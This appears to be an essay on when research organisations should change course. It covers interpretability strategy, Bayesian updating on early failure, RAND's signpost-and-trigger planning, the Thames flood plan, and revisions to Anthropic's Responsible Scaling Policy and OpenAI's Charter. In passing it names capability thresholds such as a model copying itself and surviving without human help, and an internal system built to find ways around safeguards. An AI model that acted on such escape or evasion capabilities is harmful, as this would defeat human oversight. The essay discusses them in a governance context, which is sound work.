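The main objection to demanding early results is that it will drive out the research the world may need most. One commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement argued that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. If they had considered only plans that would pay off within ten years, they might never have begun. The commenter worried that much of the AI safety field no longer tries to solve the whole problem. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from more modest improvements, and that many people think such improvements can greatly reduce the risk from AI.

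The DeepMind team accepts much of the objection. It agrees that the most important insights may come from undirected research and thinks some of the field should pursue it, though its own members disagree about how much of it to do. But it expects researchers to do too much of this work, because they find it the most appealing. It also argues that the hard part is finding out which ideas are great, rather than persevering with them.

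A rough calculation shows when this reply works. Suppose one team drops each idea after two weeks without promising results, and another gives each idea six months. One idea in 20 is excellent, and an excellent idea has a 20% chance of producing promising results within two weeks and a 90% chance within six months. The first team will try about 100 ideas before it recognises an excellent one, which takes about 200 weeks. The second will try only about 22, but this takes about 580 weeks. The first team finds one sooner as long as more than about 7% of excellent ideas produce promising results within two weeks, whatever proportion of all ideas are excellent.

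But the calculation assumes that the team never runs out of ideas and that bad ideas never look promising. If a problem has only five serious approaches, a team that gives each one two weeks will abandon all five within ten weeks, probably including the right one. The objection is therefore strongest for deep theoretical problems, where good approaches are few and take a long time to show results, and weaker for experiments on current models, where researchers can try many ideas with little effort.

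The DeepMind announcement also describes a case that supports the critics. A project supervised by Lindsey began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers explored without a clear goal for a month or two before they found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to represent the character. They then turned this finding into practical tasks, such as making models harder to manipulate. If they had looked for a proxy task at the start, the project might have produced nothing. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can work with looser limits because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models, where it has a good chance of finding something interesting.

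*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, posted a few days after the DeepMind announcement, defends full reverse-engineering more directly. Its author argues that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that the field has made plenty of progress towards simpler explanations that still match what the network does. The DeepMind team argues that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good elsewhere, but it does not claim that full reverse-engineering is useless or should stop.

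That argument depends on how many people still work on reverse-engineering, which the team found hard to tell even in 2025. Since then, Anthropic's team has shifted its focus too. If many groups leave because of the same disappointing results, each may be right about its own choice, but the field may end up with too few people on the ambitious approach. A group deciding now should count who is left rather than rely on a year-old judgement about crowding.

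Ambitious researchers sometimes point out that critics have been wrong before. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts argues along these lines, recalling many areas that went from apparent dead ends to "the thing defining the future". This shows that experts can dismiss good work, but we would also need to know how many apparent dead ends really were dead ends. Sceptics and enthusiasts both tend to remember the cases in which they were right. One commenter on the DeepMind announcement had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open safety problems and thought the team's disappointment was entirely foreseeable.

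### How much early failure should count

MIRI told its donors not to expect immediate success. A lack of early success is still a signal, and the signal's likelihood ratio determines how much it should count against a programme. The example institute puts the chance that its theory works at 50%. The table shows how it should revise that estimate after each of three possible tests, all at the end of the programme's second year.

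| Test | Chance of passing if the theory works | Chance of passing if it doesn't | Belief after failing | Belief after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic step that the theory can hardly do without | 95% | 50% | 9% | 66% |
| Useful result in a simplified case | 60% | 20% | 33% | 75% |
| Early breakthrough | 5% | 1% | 49% | 83% |

The institute should switch if the probability it gives to the theory being right falls below about 24%. Failing at the basic step would be enough to lower it that far. If the institute fails to get a result in a simplified case, it should continue, but a second failure that was equally strong evidence would lower the probability to 20%, and it should then switch. The lack of an early breakthrough is almost no evidence against the theory, because a breakthrough was unlikely even if the theory was right.

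The basic step is therefore the best test, although passing it would be the least impressive. The institute has a 27.5% chance of failing it. If it failed, it would gain about 21 units by switching to applied work, assuming its AI timeline was the same and it had lost nothing by waiting. That makes the test worth about 5.9 units, around four times as much as watching for the report that AI does most of a company's research. An organisation that forecasts AI well but doesn't test its own work may be missing the more valuable information.

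A forecast of slow progress can also keep a programme going for too long. If the institute looked only for breakthroughs, and each year without one had the same small effect, it would take 28 years for its belief that the theory works to fall below 24%. But a theory that ought to take five years should have produced some results by then. Suppose that after five years it would have an 80% chance of producing a convincing result if it works, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Without such a result, the institute's belief would fall from 50% to 18%. MIRI's warning to donors was reasonable, but it gave no date after which a lack of success would count against the research.

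Even theoretical research can be tested before it reaches its final goal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to estimate how likely a model is to fail catastrophically by analysing its internal structure, rather than waiting for a failure to appear in testing. Nobody can yet do this for a powerful model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the agenda has developed over about 15 months around the Matching Sampling Principle, under which such estimates must be competitive with the ordinary method of running the model on many samples. This has given ARC concrete technical problems to solve, and Winer says that progress on them has clarified the larger goal. Winer works at ARC, so his optimism is weak evidence by itself, but a mathematician outside ARC could check whether one of its methods beats sampling.

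## Conditions for change written in advance

The example institute can learn a lot by testing a basic step of its theory, but only if its staff agree beforehand what a failure would mean. Otherwise the theorists can say the step was harder than they expected and ask for another year. They may be right, but they would probably say the same if the theory were hopeless. The institute can make such excuses harder to accept by writing down, before anyone knows the result, what would lead it to change its plan.

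### Assumption-Based Planning

The research organisation RAND developed a method for this while helping the United States Army to plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into a most likely future, but after the Soviet bloc collapsed, no single future seemed very likely. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, proposed starting from the existing plan and asking what its authors had taken for granted. Their method has five steps:

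1. List the important assumptions. These are claims about the future that would force a significant change of plan if they were false. Few organisations write theirs down, so planners usually have to find them through documents and interviews.
2. Find the vulnerable ones. Planners look for events that could make an assumption false within the period the plan covers. The events need only be plausible.
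3. Choose signposts, which show that an assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail. They should be unambiguous and hard for anyone to fake.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, or more likely to fail if its failure would be welcome.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for a failure. Planners imagine a world in which the assumption has already failed, and work out what they would wish they had done.

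Planners can take the last three steps in any order once they have finished the first two. Dewar, in a 2002 book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes the assumptions to watch as "load-bearing" and vulnerable. The example institute assumes that its office lease will be renewed, but this assumption is not load-bearing because the institute could move. The assumption that its theory will work is load-bearing, since the foundational programme has little value if the theory fails.

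There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues concede that nobody can prove its value in the short term, or by following one plan for years with no other plan to compare it with. They point out that Army planners found it useful, but planners might say the same of a method that made them feel thorough without improving their plans.

### Signposts and triggers

A signpost is an indicator that an organisation watches to see whether an assumption still holds. A trigger is a stated value of a signpost at which a stated action or review follows. RAND used "signpost" for both, but it helps to separate them. In 2025 ARIA had signposts but no trigger, so it depended on a chance remark to stop its selection process.

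Some triggers start a review, and others change the plan automatically. If the example institute reviews its plan unnecessarily, it loses about 1 unit. If it switches programmes unnecessarily, it loses 12 units, and another 12 if it switches back. It can therefore accept frequent false alarms from a trigger that starts a review, but it needs much better evidence for one that changes the plan.

Automatic triggers work best when an organisation can measure something very close to its goal. X, Alphabet's laboratory for experimental technology, ended Foghorn, a project to make fuel from seawater, because the project fell short of a cost target X had set in advance. Fuel that costs too much won't replace petrol even if the chemistry works, so the cost target was a good test of the whole project. A theory of AI safety has no comparably direct measure of success.

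### Leaving enough time to act

A trigger is useless if it comes too late for the organisation to respond. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, shows how planners can allow for this. It covers London's flood defences for the rest of the century, including the Thames Barrier, whose movable gates keep tidal surges out of the city. The planners assumed sea level would rise by 90 centimetres by 2100 but made the plan adaptable to a rise of up to 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016).

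The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) describes the Thames Estuary plan's ten indicators, which range from sea level and river flows to people and property on the floodplain. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* reports that the agency also monitors wildlife habitat and the condition of the defences. The agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. A chart in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* shows how often the Thames Barrier closes each year and marks decision points and lead times.

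The first full update, in 2023, moved several dates in the 2012 plan. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brought the deadline for choosing how to replace or improve the Barrier forward from 2050 to 2040. This leaves enough time for planning and approval before construction, since on current projections the chosen option has to be working by 2070. The deadline for raising defences upstream of the Barrier also moved, from 2065 to 2050.

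The deadline for the downstream defences stayed at 2040, but the agency now expects planning to take 10 to 15 years instead of five. Even if construction took no time, planning would have to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035.

For something that rises steadily, the rule is

trigger = limit − (rate of rise × lead time)

Suppose a flood wall can cope with another 40 centimetres of sea level rise, the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, and a new wall takes 30 years to complete. Work has to start by the time the sea has risen 10 centimetres. If the sea rises by 1.3 centimetres a year instead, work has to start by the time it has risen just 1 centimetre.

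AI capabilities have been growing exponentially, so the trigger has to be a fraction of the limit:

trigger = limit ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the example institute wants its applied programme ready when AI can complete tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, and it would need a year to build it. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the institute has to start when they reach about 200 hours. If it needs 18 months, it has to start at about 62 hours. Each month between a model's release and the published measurement lowers the trigger by about a further 18%.

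The Thames planners also hedged. They originally favoured two options, improving the existing Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. The 2023 update found that the options were now much closer in economic terms, so the agency is keeping all the options open and will reassess them by 2030. An AI institute can rarely wait that long, but it can keep its own options open by keeping a few people trained for the programme it isn't running.

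### Conditions for the example institute

The example institute could fit its conditions on one page. Three of its assumptions are important and vulnerable: that transformative AI will probably take more than five years, that the theory works, and that AI companies will use it.

| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger for a review | Leave foundational work if | Return if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will probably take more than five years | The institute's estimate of the chance of early arrival, recorded every quarter | Estimate reaches 50% | Estimate above 60% | Estimate below 40% |
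| The theory works | Proof of the basic step | No proof by the end of year two | Chance below 24% | Chance above 41% |
| Companies will use the theory | Companies testing an early version | None by the end of year three | Chance below 39% | Chance above 66% |

The last two columns come from the same payoffs and switching costs as before, and each figure assumes that the institute's other estimates are unchanged. The trigger for reviewing the timeline is 10 points below the threshold for leaving, because the estimate may keep rising while the institute holds the review and prepares to switch.

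Each signpost needs someone independent to be responsible for it. If the head of the foundational programme decides whether the basic step has been proved, the institute gains little by writing the condition down. The deputy director, who runs neither programme, could keep the quarterly record and call the reviews, and an outside mathematician could check the proof.

The institute can influence the third assumption through a shaping action. For example, it could ask engineers at AI companies, before the theory is finished, what they would need from it. It can do very little about when AI arrives, so it has to hedge on timing, perhaps with a small applied pilot that would make a later switch faster.

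The conditions for returning should match the reason for leaving. If the institute leaves because the basic step turns out to be false, it should go back only if the theory is repaired, even if AI timelines lengthen. The figures in the last column apply only while the theorists are still available, so the institute should set a higher threshold for returning if they have taken other jobs.

The institute should still hold a full review every January, even if no trigger has been reached, because several small changes can together justify switching. Suppose the chance of early arrival rises to 45%, the chance that the theory works falls to 35%, and the chance that companies will use it falls to 60%. None of these estimates reaches its trigger in the table, but foundational work is now worth about 33 units and applied work is worth 41.5, even after subtracting the loss from switching. The institute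 should therefore switch to applied work.

The January review also has to check whether the conditions still fit. After two years of work, the theory may be only three years from being useful, so the institute should then ask about the chance of arrival within three years and work out new thresholds.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger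 might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The action OpenAI's Charter commits it to is clear and very demanding, but the trigger is vague. OpenAI didn't say whose probability estimate would count, or who would decide whether a rival was value-aligned. Kokotajlo's forecast of November 2026 roughly meets the suggested odds, but it covers all companies together, while the Charter requires one particular rival to be close and ahead of OpenAI. The clause is weakest in a tight race, the situation it was meant to prevent, because OpenAI could always deny that anyone was ahead.

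It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. In a *November update*, the campaign group Not For Private Gain listed it, along with the rest of the Charter, as surviving OpenAI's corporate restructuring, and the text was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. But the new principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in April 2026 leave the promise out, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

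OpenAI said in its new principles that it would be transparent about when, how and why the principles change. A rival that read both documents still could not tell whether to expect help from OpenAI. OpenAI could settle this in one sentence by repeating or withdrawing its promise to help.

### A proposed condition for 80,000 Hours

When 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AGI, a commenter asked it to commit publicly to returning to its broader focus if annual investment in AI fell below a certain number of billions of dollars, or if models failed to reach a certain benchmark result by 2030. The commenter left the numbers blank for 80,000 Hours to fill in, and hoped that a specific commitment would reassure people who work on other causes.

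This would have given outsiders something to check, which the published strategy does not do. But benchmark conditions can become outdated quickly. Suppose 80,000 Hours had agreed in March 2025 to return to its previous strategy unless AI time horizons reached eight hours by 2030. Horizons were then about one hour, so this might have looked like a serious test. They reached eight hours in early 2026, so the condition would have been useless for the remaining four years.

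A fall in investment is a poor trigger for a different reason. Investment might fall because of a recession or higher interest rates, with little effect on when AGI arrives, or because companies had found much cheaper ways to train models, which would be a reason to expect AGI sooner. Even a real slowdown would not show that 80,000 Hours should return to covering every cause, since its strategy also depended on the chance to influence laws and norms that governments had not yet settled. Either condition would have been a reasonable trigger for a public review, but both leave out too much to be triggers for reversing the strategy.

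### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic wrote much more detailed conditions in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and set out the safeguards that each level required. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever a model reached a level before the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

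Anthropic also said it would pause training and investigate if a model reached a trigger before the safeguards were ready. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one and update the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to it, and senior staff would consider deleting it. The pause is automatic and comes before the review, so the company can't keep training while it argues about what the test result means.

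As in the Thames plan, the triggers allowed for lead time. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods. It aimed to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level, so that no model could go from below the warning point to the dangerous level between two tests. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not predict the margin with confidence using its techniques.

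The lower triggers did change Anthropic's behaviour. In May 2025 the company introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, including software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very much like the RSP, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He is less sure that it was worth the effort.

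Other conditions changed before they applied. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

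### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the implied promise to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic (2026) now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections but moved the stronger security that later levels would have required into its recommendations for the industry. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals.

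Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps one condition for a delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it says it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

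*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives several reasons for the change, including that it was much harder than Anthropic had expected to tell whether the triggers had been met. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky had imagined a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious harm, but late enough to persuade governments to act. He now expects a long "grey zone" in which nobody can show that a model is safe or convince others that it is dangerous. He thinks that if Anthropic paused during that period, it would look alarmist and its competitors would carry on.

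Karnofsky also thinks that Anthropic could not have met the later requirements in time. Protecting its models from the best-resourced governments might have meant stopping development for years, and he didn't think Anthropic should do that alone. Under the policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds would force a slowdown that could badly damage the company, so the staff assessing risks had a strong incentive to conclude that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt that pressure himself.

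A trigger is most likely to distort measurement when the people measuring also suffer from the result. The Thames plan never faced this problem, because the Environment Agency gains nothing by misreading a tide gauge, and arguing about definitions would not change the sea level.

### Whether the promise ever bound Anthropic

Critics replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the condition whenever it likes. One commenter on Karnofsky's post compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share private messages but reserves the right to change its privacy policy, then changes it and shares them all. The same commenter recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had said that the RSP bound the company to its commitments. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that he had only described the policy as it then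 stood, and that it had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause.

Karnofsky says the change took a year of effort after he began pushing for it in February 2025, so "we can revise anytime" does not describe what happened. He had always seen the first version of the policy as something to improve on, and he wishes people would judge each revision by whether it makes the policy better. He also notes that METR's original proposal for such policies, which he helped develop, included a way out for companies whose competitors were racing ahead.

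Anthropic's own exception to its commitments was much narrower at first. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its standards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. People who had relied on the 2023 wording therefore had good reason to think the promise was stronger than Karnofsky now describes.

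The critics are right that the promise could not bind Anthropic if its leadership was determined to break it. But a promise can still have some force if breaking it is slow and embarrassing, and this one changed what Anthropic built in 2025. It stopped having that force at the higher levels, where it would have been hardest to keep. Part of the mistake was in the original wording. Karnofsky says he already doubted in 2023 that companies could protect their models from governments if transformative AI came very soon, but thought it was good to start with an agreed goal. An organisation that expects to be unable to meet a condition should say so when it writes the condition, since others may plan around it.

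Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more positively. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They think the third option was best, because it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody will follow. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and that Anthropic still evaluates itself. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument before releasing a model, and judges that argument itself.

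Anthropic may soon have to decide whether it has crossed a threshold in its current policy. The policy counts AI research as automated if, among other conditions, capabilities are advancing at least twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. In October, METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic to be about twofold, almost exactly at the threshold. Crossing it matters less than it would have under the old policy because it no longer requires a pause, but it does require an outside review of any Risk Report from which Anthropic has removed important information.

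### A dated record of changes

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists each change to its goals with a date and usually a reason, and *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old wording. This makes it easier to see how Anthropic treats its own goals.

Anthropic met one of its goals early. It had planned to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to do so, and it finished in October. In 24 comparisons, the system beat the best outside entry 23 times and tied once. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

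Some of Anthropic's goals have also slipped. On 5 May, ten days before the first phase of a project on extreme security was due, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September so that it could work on more ordinary security improvements first. It later said that it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of the project, although it had not focused on physical security. Another goal, on checking that its models follow the principles it has written for them, was due on 1 October. Anthropic retired that goal on 19 October and acknowledged that it had not tested its arguments about alignment as extensively as it had intended.

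None of these changes looks unreasonable by itself, and a company that never moved a deadline would probably be setting easy ones. The record lets readers see if Anthropic kept postponing the demanding goals and finishing the easy ones. But outsiders can't tell whether "broadly achieved" is a fair description, because they don't have access to the prototypes.

### When a trigger should act by itself

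Karnofsky thinks triggers written years ahead are often wrong, while his critics think companies that review their own triggers will find reasons to ignore them. The best way to design triggers depends on how serious each problem is.

Suppose a trigger is right 80% of the time, and acting on it gains 20 units when it is right and loses 20 when it is wrong. The organisation could act automatically, or it could hold a review that catches every false alarm but also rejects half of the changes it should accept.

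- Automatic action: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12
- Biased review: 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 = 8

Automatic action is better than a review here unless the review rejects fewer than a quarter of the right changes. But if the trigger is right only half the time, automatic action gains nothing on average, while even the biased review gains 5. An organisation should therefore act automatically on a trigger only when the trigger is reliable and its own judgement is not. Foghorn's cost target probably met this standard, but Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities did not if Karnofsky is right about the grey zone.

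Outside judges can make a review less biased, but good ones are hard to find. Anthropic wants reviewers who understand AI safety and have no ties to the company, but Karnofsky notes that many of its employees have friends in the field and could become major donors to the groups that might do the reviewing. An unfair reviewer could also do a lot of damage, because Anthropic could not easily reply without revealing secrets. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic and has no financial stake in it, has had the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. The Future Fund planned to leave most of the judging to its own staff. The example institute would find an outside review easier to arrange than either organisation, since it has few secrets and needs only a mathematician who is available for a week.

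A public record also helps, because it makes any change to a condition visible and gives critics something definite to object to, though it can't stop the organisation from making the change. It works best when the organisation has to publish the change before it takes effect. Anthropic allows itself to publish a new version of the RSP on the day it takes effect, once its board has approved it. If it had to give six months' notice except in an emergency, each promise would bind it for at least six months, and people who disagreed would have time to say so. The exception for emergencies would need careful wording, because AI capabilities can grow severalfold in six months.

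The example institute can go further by having its main funder enforce the condition. It could ask the funder to pay for the last three years of the foundational programme only if the outside mathematician accepts the proof of the basic step by the end of year two. Otherwise, the money would go to applied work unless the institute persuaded the funder to continue the programme. The theorists could still argue for another year, but they would have to convince someone who has not spent two years on the theory.
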